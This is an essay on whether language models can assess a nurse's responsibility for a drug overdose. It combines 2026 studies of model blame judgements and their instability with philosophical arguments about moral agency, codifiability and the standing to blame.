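In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. Each question describes a bad outcome and asks the model to rate one person's responsibility or blameworthiness as high, medium, low or none. In one case, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to strike. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the platoon leader does and chooses that building anyway. A soldier who also knows about the workers carries out the order. About five-eighths of the questions come from invented cases like this one, and the rest come from personal conflicts that people described on a Reddit forum.

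Two social psychologists answered the same questions independently, without seeing the models' answers. Grok-4.3 agreed with them most often overall, choosing the same level 58.00% of the time, averaged over responsibility and blame. Among the 23 open models, which ranged from 0.5 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), agreement rose with size. Yu and colleagues warn that these models also differ in family and training, so size may not fully explain the increase.

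On responsibility alone, Grok-4.3 scored 56%, whereas always giving the most common answer would score about 41%. The lead is small, but part of the model's disagreement with the psychologists may come from the scale. The psychologists worked from written definitions of the four levels and practised on a trial set, while the models got only the names of the levels. A model could therefore assess a case as the psychologists did and still rate it "medium" where they rated it "high".

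Comparing rankings largely avoids this problem. For each invented case, Yu and colleagues also checked whether a model ranked the people involved in the same order as the psychologists did. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Grok-4.3 scored 0.552 for responsibility and 0.702 for blame, an average of 0.627.

The pump case resembles the cases where the models did worst. When the people involved had no authority over one another, Grok-4.3's ranking agreement for responsibility was 0.665. It fell to 0.320 for chains of command and to 0.231 for cases with a supervisor and a subordinate, such as a graduate student who makes a mistake in the laboratory. The last figure may exaggerate the problem, because these cases have only two people, and if both get the same level, there is no ranking to compare. But no model matched the psychologists on more than 52% of the responsibility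 questions in these cases either, and always answering "high" would have been right on about 60% of a sample of them. On blame in the same cases, GPT-5-mini reached 67%. A model this weak on responsibility could easily misjudge how it divides between the nurse and the manager who left her alone.

Grok-4.3 also agreed with the psychologists less often about responsibility when people had an excuse. It matched them on 63% of responsibility questions about people who could foresee the harm, but on only 48% about people who could not. The gap was about as large between people who could have prevented the harm and people who could not. On blame, both gaps nearly disappeared. These groups of cases differ in other ways too, so the excuses may not explain the gaps. Still, the nurse has both excuses, since she did not know this alarm mattered and could not have corrected the dose alone, so hers is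 the kind of case in which the model agreed with the psychologists less often about responsibility.

### Responsible, but not at fault

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models read about two patients who need the same kidney and are alike except that Patient B smoked, drank heavily, abused drugs or ate badly. Hosseini and colleagues compared the models' ratings with those that Chan and colleagues collected from people in a 2024 study.

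| Question about Patient B | Scale | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit? | 1 to 5 | 4.43 | 4.42 |
| Responsible for the organ failure? | 1 to 5 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| Responsible for not getting the kidney? | 1 to 5 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Own fault for not getting the kidney? | 1 to 7 | 2.90 | 4.84 |
| Unfair to decide on the basis of the habit? | 1 to 7 | 5.61 | 3.90 |

On the first three questions, the models with extended reasoning were statistically indistinguishable from people. The question about fault produced a real split. The midpoint of that scale is 4, so people on average leaned towards saying it was the patient's own fault, and the models leaned against it. (The last two questions come from a separate set of cases, in which Patient B had always given up the habit, so one can't compare the "responsible" and "fault" rows directly. The difference between models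 and people within each row is unaffected.)

People and models differed in the same way over who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% gave it to Patient A, who had no such habit, while the models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of runs. Hosseini and colleagues also examined the reasoning of five model configurations. In 97% of the answers that rated the patient with the habit highly responsible but still opted for a random decision, the model acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness.

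A model might therefore agree that the nurse was responsible for the override but not that losing her licence would be her own fault. A disciplinary panel that saw only the first answer could wrongly assume that the model would also agree with the second claim. Applying the pattern to this case is a guess, because refusing someone a scarce organ is quite different from disciplining a nurse, and Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether the gap would persist under a legal framing.

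Their other main result is more relevant to the nurse. In the second set of cases, they varied what Patient B could have known about the risk. When the patient had no access to the information and most people in the community were also unaware, the models' average rating of responsibility for the habit fell from 6.38 to 3.87 on the 7-point scale, and their rating of fault fell from 3.82 to 1.45. People's average ratings varied by only 0.03 for the habit and 0.61 for fault. The models rated a patient who knew the risk and one who could easily have found out similarly. They rated a patient who had been misinformed much like one who had no access to the information.

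This suggests that, in the pump case, a model would judge the nurse who left the information sheet unread much as if she had read it. If the hospital had never issued a sheet, or a trainer had told her that the alarm meant nothing, the model would probably assign her little blame, though the people in the 2024 study might well still have blamed her.

### The same verdict with a different motive

How people judge someone often depends on why she acted. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) examined whether models that agree with people about a person's character also agree about her motives. In the scenario they used, a physician learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps silent or reports it to the hospital, an outside authority or the press. Five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and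 gpt-oss-120b) rated the physician's moral character and four possible motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher compared these ratings with answers that Brotzeller and colleagues had collected from two groups, one of 125 people and one of 742.

Most of the models broadly agreed with the people that reporting the fraud shows better character than keeping silent. Their average character ratings correlated with those of the smaller group at 0.90 to 0.95. These correlations are limited evidence of agreement because each is based on only four averages, one for each of the physician's options. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the press almost the same (4.09 and 4.08).

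People and the models attributed different motives to a physician who reported the fraud. Compared with a silent physician, people in the smaller group thought that one who reported it acted much more from duty (up 2.55 points), no more from a wish to help others (down 0.01), and somewhat more from hostility towards a colleague (up 0.66). All five models rated the wish to help higher as well, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and their ratings of hostility changed by between −0.38 and +0.49.

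People who attributed more hostility to the physician also thought less of the physician's character. This link was weaker in four of the five models, but many of the models' ratings were close to the top of the scale, which can make such links look weaker than they are. A link between two ratings also does not show that one caused the other. Still, if the pattern is real, it matters for cases like the nurse's.

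Suppose a nurse overrides an alarm and says she did it because her patient could not wait. If that is true, a model that tends to assume kind motives will judge her correctly. If her messages show that she did it to get a colleague into trouble, people would judge her very differently, but a model whose verdicts depend little on hostile motives might hardly change its view. Nobody would have noticed this from the model's score on ordinary cases, because few nurses override alarms out of spite.

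### The same case in other words

A verdict should also stay the same when a story is reworded without changing the facts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 conflicts from the Reddit forum that Yu and colleagues also drew on, where narrators ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote each story in 11 ways. Some versions changed a trivial detail, some changed the narrator's point of view, and some added a sentence meant to sway the reader, such as one saying that everyone had taken the narrator's side. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged who was at fault. The study compared these judgments with each model's usual verdict on the original story, and did not have people judge the rewritten versions.

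Overall, 12.4% of verdicts changed. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate as when the models judged an unchanged story again. The persuasive additions changed 10.8%, and a new point of view changed 24.3%.

How often a verdict changed depended a lot on the original verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report changes in 54.0% of verdicts of "no one at fault", 50.6% of "all at fault", 29.8% of "self at fault" (the narrator) and 8.9% of "other at fault". The exact levels are doubtful because they don't fit the overall rate of 12.4%. "Other at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so even if all the rest had changed only 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be about 18%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also give a different figure for "no one at fault" elsewhere, 30.2%. The extremes are probably in the right order, since "no one at fault" was also the least stable verdict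 and "other at fault" the most stable when they changed the instructions instead of the story.

A sensible verdict on the overdose is that the nurse, the maker and the hospital all fell short. This is close to "all at fault", so it may be one of the fragile verdicts. The verdict could also depend on whether the panel receives the nurse's own statement or an incident report that describes her in the third person, since retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. The nurse could also harm her case by defending herself, because adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. In a story about a man who questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, that line moved three of the four models from blaming nobody to blaming him. Defensiveness is hardly evidence about whether a nurse followed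 her professional code, though one could argue that it is evidence of a person's attitude, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that the added sentences may carry some moral information.

Changing the instructions affected verdicts even more than changing the story. On unaltered stories, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the model had to explain itself before giving a verdict, and 22.5% changed when the same instructions moved to a different part of the prompt. When the models saw only the story, with no instruction to judge, the share of "self at fault" verdicts fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many replies gave no verdict at all. Another model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample of them agreed only 66.1% of the time. A technician who sets up the hospital's program could therefore unintentionally affect whether it blames the nurse.

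### How far people agree with one another

A model cannot be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. In Yu and colleagues' study, two psychologists gave the same answer to 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions, and the 1,161 on which they differed were removed. A perfect score was therefore possible on the remaining questions, and disagreement between the psychologists cannot explain why the best model reached only 58%. But the score does not show how models handle cases that divide experts, and the pump case may be one of them.

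Two people trained on the same guidelines are also a narrow sample of humanity. In the kidney study, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B, and about 29% preferred to decide at random. A model that decides at random differs from the majority but matches more than a quarter of the people.

Someone who favours machine evaluation can point to some evidence that people are inconsistent too. Hosseini and colleagues cite several studies of kidney allocation that found individual people's answers diverse and unstable. In the whistleblower data, people who had heard about the physician second-hand attributed less of a sense of duty than people who read of the events as a recent occurrence in their own team. The models were steadier on this comparison, with ratings that differed by at most 0.07 points, compared with 0.34 for people. However, the two groups of people also differed in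 age and recruitment, so the way they heard the story may not explain the difference.

Rewording changes machine evaluators' verdicts, but that alone is not a good reason to reject them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results don't show whether a disciplinary panel would change fewer than 24% of its verdicts after reading the same events from another point of view, and it might change more.

The reply works less well when the slant is consistent. People on a panel often err in different directions, so some of their errors cancel. Most of the model configurations in the kidney study chose at random in nearly every run, so asking one of them five times would mostly produce the same answer. If every hospital used that model, its slant would affect all their nurses in the same way.

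On the other hand, unstable verdicts are much easier to detect in a model than in a panel. A hospital can submit the nurse's file to a model in ten wordings and compare the verdicts, whereas a panel would remember the case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewording a story was roughly twice as likely to change a model's verdict when its verdicts already varied a lot on repeated runs of the same story. A program could use that variation to flag unstable cases for people to examine.

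### Would newer models do better?

None of these studies covers the most capable models available in October 2026. The kidney study comes closest, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yu and colleagues tested Grok-4.3 but only smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models in the whistleblower study and the rewording study date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact error rates probably don't apply to current systems.

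We can't assume that these problems are gone in newer models, either. In Yu and colleagues' study, larger models agreed more with experts, which suggests that stronger models do too. But in the part of the kidney study that examined the models' reasoning, lightweight models decided at random in 72% of runs and the most capable ones in 98%, so the stronger models were further from the human majority. Extended reasoning brought most models' ratings of responsibility closer to people's, but not their choices of patient. In the rewording study, four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. I guess that newer models are better at following the facts of a case but no closer to people on questions of fairness, though nobody seems to have tested this.

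### Agreement and correctness

A difference between models and people counts against the models only if the people are right. The kidney study gives good reason to doubt that they always are. The models' ratings fell sharply when the patient could not have known the risk and hardly at all when the patient could easily have found out, which fits the knowledge condition for blame quite well. People's ratings barely changed in either case.

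Perhaps the people did not believe that a smoker could be unaware of the risks. If they did, most philosophers would side with the models, and training a model to agree with the majority would make it worse at judging a nurse whom nobody had told about the alarm. Hosseini and colleagues endorse neither side.

One can recognise inconsistency without knowing the right answer. If two documents report the same facts, and a model blames a nurse after reading one and clears her after reading the other, at least one verdict is wrong. But consistency doesn't show that a verdict is right, since a program that always blamed the nurse would give the same verdict however the facts were worded.

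If a model reaches a correct verdict for the wrong reason, that verdict may be a poor guide to how it will judge the next case. Yu and colleagues have some evidence on models' reasons from five small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They located internal patterns that correspond to five factors in human blame: whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the harm, could prevent it, and had a duty to prevent it. They then strengthened or weakened one pattern at a time and recorded whether the verdict changed as psychological theory predicts. When they altered the patterns for intention or duty in the later-middle layers, the verdict changed as predicted in all five models. The results for foreknowledge varied between models, and altering the pattern for ability to prevent the harm had the fewest significant effects.

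So these models' verdicts probably depend on more than surface wording. But the nurse's best defence is that she could not have prevented the overdose, and the evidence that models consider preventability is weaker than for any other factor. A failed test does not prove that a model ignores preventability, and larger models may handle it better.

A more basic problem with using these studies to decide whether a model can apply a standard is that their questions about who is responsible, blameworthy or of good character also leave the standard unstated. A nursing regulator, by contrast, has a written code and must decide whether the override breached it. (Court cases also come with written rules, but they raise further questions about legal reasoning.) A model could judge blame oddly in general and still apply a clear rule correctly, or the reverse.

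In a more relevant test, researchers would give a model and several experienced assessors the same code and the same file, and ask each to name any rule the nurse broke and the facts that show it. They could then change one fact at a time, such as whether she had seen the information sheet or whether a second nurse was on the ward, and compare how the model's and the assessors' verdicts change. They should also give some of the assessors a reworded file, to find out whether rewording affects people's verdicts less than it affects the models'.

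## Does judging responsibility require being a moral agent?

Suppose a language model matched the best human assessors on such a test. It named the rule the nurse broke, cited the facts that showed she had broken it, and changed its verdict only when a relevant fact changed. Some philosophers would still deny that it had judged her. Others would say that even if it had, it was in no position to blame her.

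How much these objections rule out depends on what the model says about the nurse. It could write any of these sentences:

- "Her override contributed." This states a cause.
- "She was at fault." This compares what she did with a standard and finds that she fell short of it without a justification.
- "I blame you." This addresses the nurse and holds her failure against her.

### The capacity argument

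The argument that a machine cannot judge has three premises:

1. To judge someone is to appreciate the moral reasons in her case and to reach a verdict because of them.
2. Moral reasons cannot be reduced to rules, and a machine can only follow rules.
3. Nothing matters to a machine, so even when its verdict is correct, it has not reached that verdict for moral reasons.

If premise 1 is true, either of the other two premises is enough to show that a machine's verdict on the nurse is not a judgement.

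Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, defended a related view in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculating, from choosing, which takes judgement. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity". He thought a computer, which has not lived a human life, ought not to do a judge's work even if it could. The capacity argument has the stronger conclusion that a computer cannot do a judge's work, however good its rulings look.

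In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, the calculation at which computers already excel, from judgement, which is deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for acting on the result. Suppose the rota in the nurse's file has a blank where the second nurse should have signed. A system that only reckons will conclude that the nurse was absent. Someone with judgement cares whether the nurse was on the ward and knows that the rota is only a record, so she goes and asks.

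A program can go and ask too, if somebody has told it to check records against each other. Smith would presumably answer that it still doesn't care about the result. But then the difference no longer shows in what the program does, and it becomes harder to say what the nurse loses by it. (Smith was writing about the AI of 2019 and where he expected its methods to lead. He did not claim that no machine could ever have judgement.)

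### Rules and cases

The claim that morality does not reduce to rules is much older than AI. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use it to argue against weapons that choose their own targets. They say that moral judgement is not codifiable, meaning that no list of rules settles every case, because applying a rule takes sensitivity and imagination that the rule does not supply. Even John Stuart Mill, who believed in one supreme moral principle, thought rules of conduct always need exceptions.

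Suppose the hospital's code says that nurses must never override an alarm. One night a patient's heart stops while the pump's alarm is sounding, and everyone agrees the nurse was right to silence it and deal with the heart first. So the hospital adds an exception for emergencies. Then another nurse overrides an alarm she had plenty of time to read, citing an emergency two beds away, and the hospital has to qualify the exception too.

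Véliz (2021) gives a similar example in *Moral zombies*. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid making people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. But a doctor who makes a child cry by vaccinating them does nothing wrong. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine is still following a proxy for the moral reason, and the proxy will fail again in a case nobody thought of.

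Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, calls programs that start from written principles top-down. These programs face the frame problem: any new piece of information could matter, and no general rule determines in advance which will. Misselhorn does not think this is fatal, since a partial set of principles may be enough. For instance, a program that assesses only drug errors does not need rules about unrelated matters such as adultery.

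Bottom-up systems learn from examples instead, and language models are mostly of this kind. The objection doesn't apply to them if "not codifiable" means that nobody can write down a manageable list of principles that gives the right answer in every case, because a trained network does not work from such a list. It does apply if "not codifiable" means that no computation could give the right answers, but this is a far stronger claim, and the difficulty of writing rules is poor evidence for it. Nobody can write down rules for recognising a friend's face, yet programs trained on examples recognise faces very well.

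Particularists, the philosophers most sceptical of moral principles, give some reason to expect more from learning systems. They compare moral competence to perception, or to a practical wisdom that people acquire through upbringing and experience, which is why Misselhorn connects their view with the bottom-up approach.

Learning from cases has problems of its own, though. A program that trains on the decisions of past disciplinary panels learns to predict what panels decide, which is again a proxy for what they should decide. If the panels were too hard on junior nurses, the program will be too. Véliz expects machines to fail in situations unlike any they have met before, and how often that happens with a trained model is something one has to measure. (The results in the previous section were mixed.)

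Misselhorn worries that it is hard to tell when a system has really acquired a moral capacity, to predict what it will do next, or to reconstruct how it reached a decision. She would confine purely bottom-up systems to the laboratory. She sees more promise in hybrid systems, where people set a framework of values and the system learns how to apply it. A hospital does something close to this when it gives a language model its nursing code and a hundred past cases.

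The codifiability objection works against the kind of program most people had in mind when philosophers first raised it, but it doesn't show that a system that learns must get cases wrong. It still gives a reason to distrust such a system, because the nurse can't read what it has learned and object to it, as they could with a written rule, even a crude one.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

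Purves and colleagues have another objection, which would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. They imagine a soldier who kills only lawful targets but is a sociopath, so moral reasons don't move him. They expect us to feel uneasy about sending him to war, and they think a machine is always like this soldier because it cannot act for the right reasons. They consider this a serious reason against such weapons, but one that large enough benefits could outweigh.

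This objection needs a distinction that Sandis draws in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* between what explains an action and the considerations a person acts on. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains why he missed it, but it is not a consideration he acted on. If he sees a doctor because he keeps oversleeping, then it is. Similarly, the unread information sheet in the nurse's file may explain why a program printed "at fault", but that doesn't settle whether the program took the sheet to count against her.

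Véliz thinks algorithms cannot be moral agents because they cannot feel. She regards them as something close to moral zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like us and behaves just like us but has no experiences. In her view, a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is only carrying out an instruction. The person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot to help, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like.

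Véliz's argument is stronger for agents than for evaluators. It relies on Hume's view that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, but an assessor mainly has to recognise that the nurse did wrong, and needs little motivation beyond what it takes to record that judgement. Hume also held that we tell virtue from vice by feeling. If he was right, an assessor without feelings could not make that distinction for itself, though it might still learn from others which acts are wrong.

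Psychopaths are often intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy. Véliz takes them to show that someone with intelligence but no moral emotion can't appreciate morality. However, researchers disagree about whether psychopaths fail to see what is wrong or see it and don't care. If they do see it, a psychopath might be a dangerous nurse but still be able to say correctly which rule another nurse broke.

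### Moral agency without a mind

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders rejected the demand for feeling and argued for a "mind-less morality". They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can adapt how it does so. It is a moral agent if it can also be the source of good or evil. They call such a system accountable for harm if it is the source of that harm, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Véliz replies that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target for praise and blame.

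Even if one accepts Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent, it does little to settle whether automated systems can judge responsibility. A pump that learned to adjust its own alarm thresholds would meet the definition, but it couldn't judge whether someone was responsible for a mistake. They show that one can use the term "moral agent" without requiring a mind, but not that everything the term then covers can judge.

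Christian List's comparison between AI systems and groups is more useful. According to *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges 2024), List holds that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A company can have all three. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not also meet the conditions for moral agency, even if existing systems do not.

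People already accept verdicts from groups, which have no feelings beyond those of their members. Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that a group can even reach a verdict that most of its members reject. Suppose a panel has to find a nurse blameworthy if she had time to respond to an alarm and knew what it meant. If the panel votes on each condition separately, a majority could accept each one, and the panel would find her blameworthy even though most members think one of the conditions was not met.

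| Panel member | Did she have time? | Did she know? | Is she to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Lay member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the two questions of fact and draws its conclusion from the results, it finds her to blame, although only the chair believes she is.

A defender of the capacity argument can answer that people understood every part of this verdict, since a human majority supported each of the two findings. This seems right, and the example shows only that no single person has to hold the whole verdict. It is much less clear whether the understanding could also come from people less directly involved, such as those who wrote a program's code and those who decided the past cases it learned from.

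Misselhorn treats moral agency as a matter of degree. She builds on a classification by the philosopher James Moor:

- An ethical impact agent is anything with good or bad effects on people, such as a watch that reminds its owner of appointments.
- An implicit ethical agent has values built into its design, as the pump does with its alarm.
- An explicit ethical agent picks out morally relevant information and reaches decisions on that basis, roughly as a chess program does with a position on the board.
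- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are really about something) and free will.

Misselhorn thinks machines can be explicit agents. They need only quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, states that function like beliefs and desires but involve no experience. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (2022), she places such machines between two figures from Kant, the person who acts from duty and the merchant who is honest only because it is good for business. The merchant's honesty happens to coincide with his interest, whereas an explicit agent acts as a result of processing moral information. She also insists that these machines are not morally responsible for what they do.

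An evaluator of this kind might be good enough to find the nurse at fault. Véliz denies that such an evaluator can exist, because she thinks nothing without sentience can identify moral problems and respond to them adequately. If she is predicting what machines can do, her claim can be tested, and language models already pick up many of the facts that matter to blame, though unevenly. If she means that a response must involve feeling to count as adequate, no test could count for or against her claim, and Misselhorn can accept it and still keep her category of explicit agents.

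However, Misselhorn also concedes that a chatbot's moral agency depends on people interpreting its output. If humanity died out while a chatbot that recognises mental crises and offers help was still running, she says, the chatbot would stop being a moral agent because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen. The last human being would still be a moral agent. Similarly, "She was at fault" on a hospital's screen is a finding about the nurse only because people read it as one, under a code they understand.

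A more direct reply to Véliz is that caring may not require feeling. Altehenger and her co-authors argue in another paper that some AI systems can be blameworthy, in the everyday sense that their behaviour shows the quality of their will. They rely on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire, which holds that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are not what makes something a desire. Véliz also cites Arpaly, for the claim that a responsible agent has to care about moral considerations. So the two sides agree that caring matters, but disagree about whether it requires feeling. If it doesn't, premise 3 may be false of some machines. But someone would still have to show that a particular language model cares about treating the nurse fairly, and not just about producing the sort of text its training rewarded.

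### When a finding is enough

Even if one accepts that machines do not judge, one can ask why that matters if their findings are correct. Sparrow (2021) gives probably the best answer in *Why machines cannot be moral*. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will most likely live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. If Adam tells them to stop, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three other people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts. He follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

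Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who does what a mechanic says about his car. Nobody thinks Brian or Charles shallow, but Adam seems to have hardly thought at all. Sparrow argues that anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, but Adam's dilemma is his own. If the decision was wrong, Adam will be the one who feels remorse, and it won't help that the app was reliable.

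Sparrow also argues that how much weight a person's moral advice deserves depends partly on the life they have lived. This is why the same sentence can be profound when one person says it and banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines have no such life, so they cannot stand behind their words. He concludes that training a system on people's ethical judgements is hopeless, because there is no body of ethical truths that it could learn separately from the people who express them.

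Some of the questions about the nurse are more like Charles's than like Adam's. If the code gives her one minute to respond to an alarm and the pump's log shows that she overrode the alarm without responding, any competent assessor can tell that she breached the code. It would be odd for her to object that the assessor had never suffered. Sparrow himself accepts that facts, and even explanations of ethical theory, have the same value whoever supplies them.

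Other questions are more personal, such as whether she treated the patient with compassion and how much forty false alarms should excuse at the end of a night shift. An assessor who has worked such nights can offer something here that a textbook can't, and on Sparrow's view a machine is in the same position as the textbook. What to do about her is also a decision for the panel in Sparrow's sense. The panel would be much like Adam if it ended her career because an app recommended it and felt untroubled afterwards.

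Still, wisdom and a hard life do not guarantee a correct verdict. If the panel misreads the log and finds her at fault for an alarm that never sounded, its members' moral seriousness does not help her, and she would be better off with a program that reached the correct verdict.

### The standing argument

A machine could meet every condition so far and still have no right to blame anyone. This objection also has three premises:

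1. To hold someone responsible is to address a demand to her, and not only to describe what she did.
2. Only a fellow member of the moral community, who is open to the same demands, has the standing to do this.
3. A machine is not a member of the moral community.

If they are all true, a machine cannot hold the nurse responsible, even when everything it says about her is correct.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson points out that if someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. He calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show us. They also include indignation, which we feel on other people's behalf, and guilt, which we feel towards ourselves. After the overdose, the patient might resent the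 nurse, his daughter might be indignant, and the nurse might feel guilty.

Some facts remove the reason for resentment without changing how we see the person, for instance that the nurse didn't know what the alarm meant. Others lead us to stop seeing someone as a person to resent at all, as with a small child or someone who is severely deranged. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train them. A program that rates how likely the nurse is to override another alarm encourages its users to take this attitude towards her, which is not a way of blaming her. The attitude isn't always insulting. Strawson thought we can take it towards ordinary adults for a while, for example as an aid to policy, and safety investigators often do so on purpose.

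In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall asks what gives one person the authority to make demands of another. Suppose a visitor is standing on a patient's foot. The patient could point out that his foot hurts and that the world would be better with less pain in it. This is a reason for her to move, but anyone could have mentioned it, and it would be just as good a reason if nobody did. Or he could demand that she get off his foot. This gives her a different kind of reason, which depends on his authority to make the demand and her ability to recognise it and hold herself to it. Darwall thinks the authority to make moral demands is mutual, so anyone who makes them is also subject to them.

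A machine at the bedside can report that someone is standing on the patient's foot and pass on the patient's demand that the person move. The dispute is over whether it can make a demand on its own authority.

People can lose the authority to blame. A colleague who overrides alarms every night is a hypocrite if he blames the nurse for doing it once. According to the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, this is wrong because the colleague shields himself from criticism while exposing her to it, although they are equals. The manager who cut the staff is complicit, since he helped create the situation in which her override did harm, so he too is in a poor position to blame her. If either of them blames her, she can fairly tell him to look at himself first, even if what he says is true.

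A machine never had the standing to blame others, so it deserves no credit for keeping that standing by never overriding an alarm or cutting a budget. The organisation behind it may also bear much of the responsibility. If the pump's maker supplies the program that finds the nurse at fault, using a program to deliver that judgement does not make the maker less complicit.

One objection to premise 1 is that much blame is not addressed to anyone. Altehenger and Menges count unspoken resentment and quietly unfriending someone as blame, and note that most blame takes place behind the wrongdoer's back. A follower of Darwall could reply that silent resentment is a demand one keeps to oneself. This is plausible, but it is less plausible that quietly unfriending someone is also a demand.

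Premise 2 seems too strict for institutions. A referee can send off a player without being subject to the rules of the game himself, because his authority comes from his office. Similarly, a nursing regulator can reprimand a nurse even if the official who signs the letter was once a careless nurse. If standing can come from an office, someone can have it without being a fellow member who answers to the same demands. Whether a machine should ever hold such an office is a separate question about authority, which comes up again in the discussion of binding verdicts.

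On premise 3, List would say that a sufficiently capable machine could become a member. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) denies that capacities determine membership. On this account, people confer standing on one another within a practice of tracking what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say. People assess a language model's outputs within that practice, but the model has no standing because it does not itself track anyone's commitments.

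If people confer standing, though, it isn't obvious why they could never confer it on a machine. They would have good reason to hesitate, because blame between people allows the blamed person to respond. When a colleague blames the nurse, she can ask how he deals with alarms himself, demand an apology if he turns out to be wrong, and hold him to the same standard next week. She can't do any of this with a current language model in a way that has consequences for the model. Demands would go only from the model to the nurse, which Darwall's account rules out.

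### What would a machine's blame achieve?

Altehenger and Menges start from what blame does for people rather than what it presupposes. They argue that if blaming some kind of thing would still serve enough of blame's valuable functions, we have a reason to blame it, though other reasons may outweigh this one. Their main example is a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed above the safety of pedestrians. They conclude that blaming the car would still serve most of these functions.

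They do not discuss machines that blame people. The right-hand column of the table extends their reasoning to that case, and they may not agree with the extension.

| Function of blame | People blame a machine (Altehenger and Menges) | A machine blames the nurse (extension) |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Probably fails, since blame does not harm the machine, and is not valuable anyway | Possible, since it can hurt her, but no more valuable |
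| Changing behaviour | Works if the machine can learn from blame | May work, but a plain warning might do as well |
| Starting a moral conversation | Works, at least among the people who discuss the machine | Works in part, but the machine has nothing to forgive |
| Protest | Works | Fails, unless the machine passes on someone else's protest |
| Signalling one's values | Works | Fails, or signals the values of whoever runs the machine |
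| Managing relationships | Works for some relationships | Works in part, but may not be blame |

Protest and signalling work very differently when a machine is blamed than when a machine does the blaming. Altehenger and Menges argue that these functions concern the blamer and any witnesses more than the target. A pedestrian who curses the car stands up for herself and shows others that she cares about safety, whether or not the car understands. When a machine does the cursing, it may have no commitments to defend or display. Observers can also learn something from human blame because it is often a quick reaction that is hard to fake. A language model can produce indignation on request, against the nurse or against her accusers, so observers learn very little from it.

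Blame involving machines can more easily prompt conversation. Altehenger and Menges see no obstacle to people discussing a machine's conduct with one another, since people can usefully discuss the crimes of long-dead slaveholders, who cannot answer. Similarly, a machine's accusation might get the ward staff talking about the alarms. The nurse could even explain herself to a language model, and it might change its verdict. But blame between people often ends with one asking for forgiveness and the other granting it. Altehenger and Menges find it unclear whether a language model can ask for forgiveness or receive it. It is no clearer how one could grant forgiveness, since it has no grievance to give up.

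Altehenger and Menges's account of managing relationships draws on T. M. Scanlon's view that blaming someone means registering that she has damaged a relationship and changing one's attitudes to match. Scanlon thinks that being able to make decisions and reliably conform to a relationship's standards is enough to be a party to it, and Altehenger and Menges infer that some machines qualify. If so, a program that draws up the rota and stops scheduling the nurse to work nights alone has revised its relationship with her. That could be useful, but it resembles a bank's program lowering a customer's credit limit, which most people would call managing a risk.

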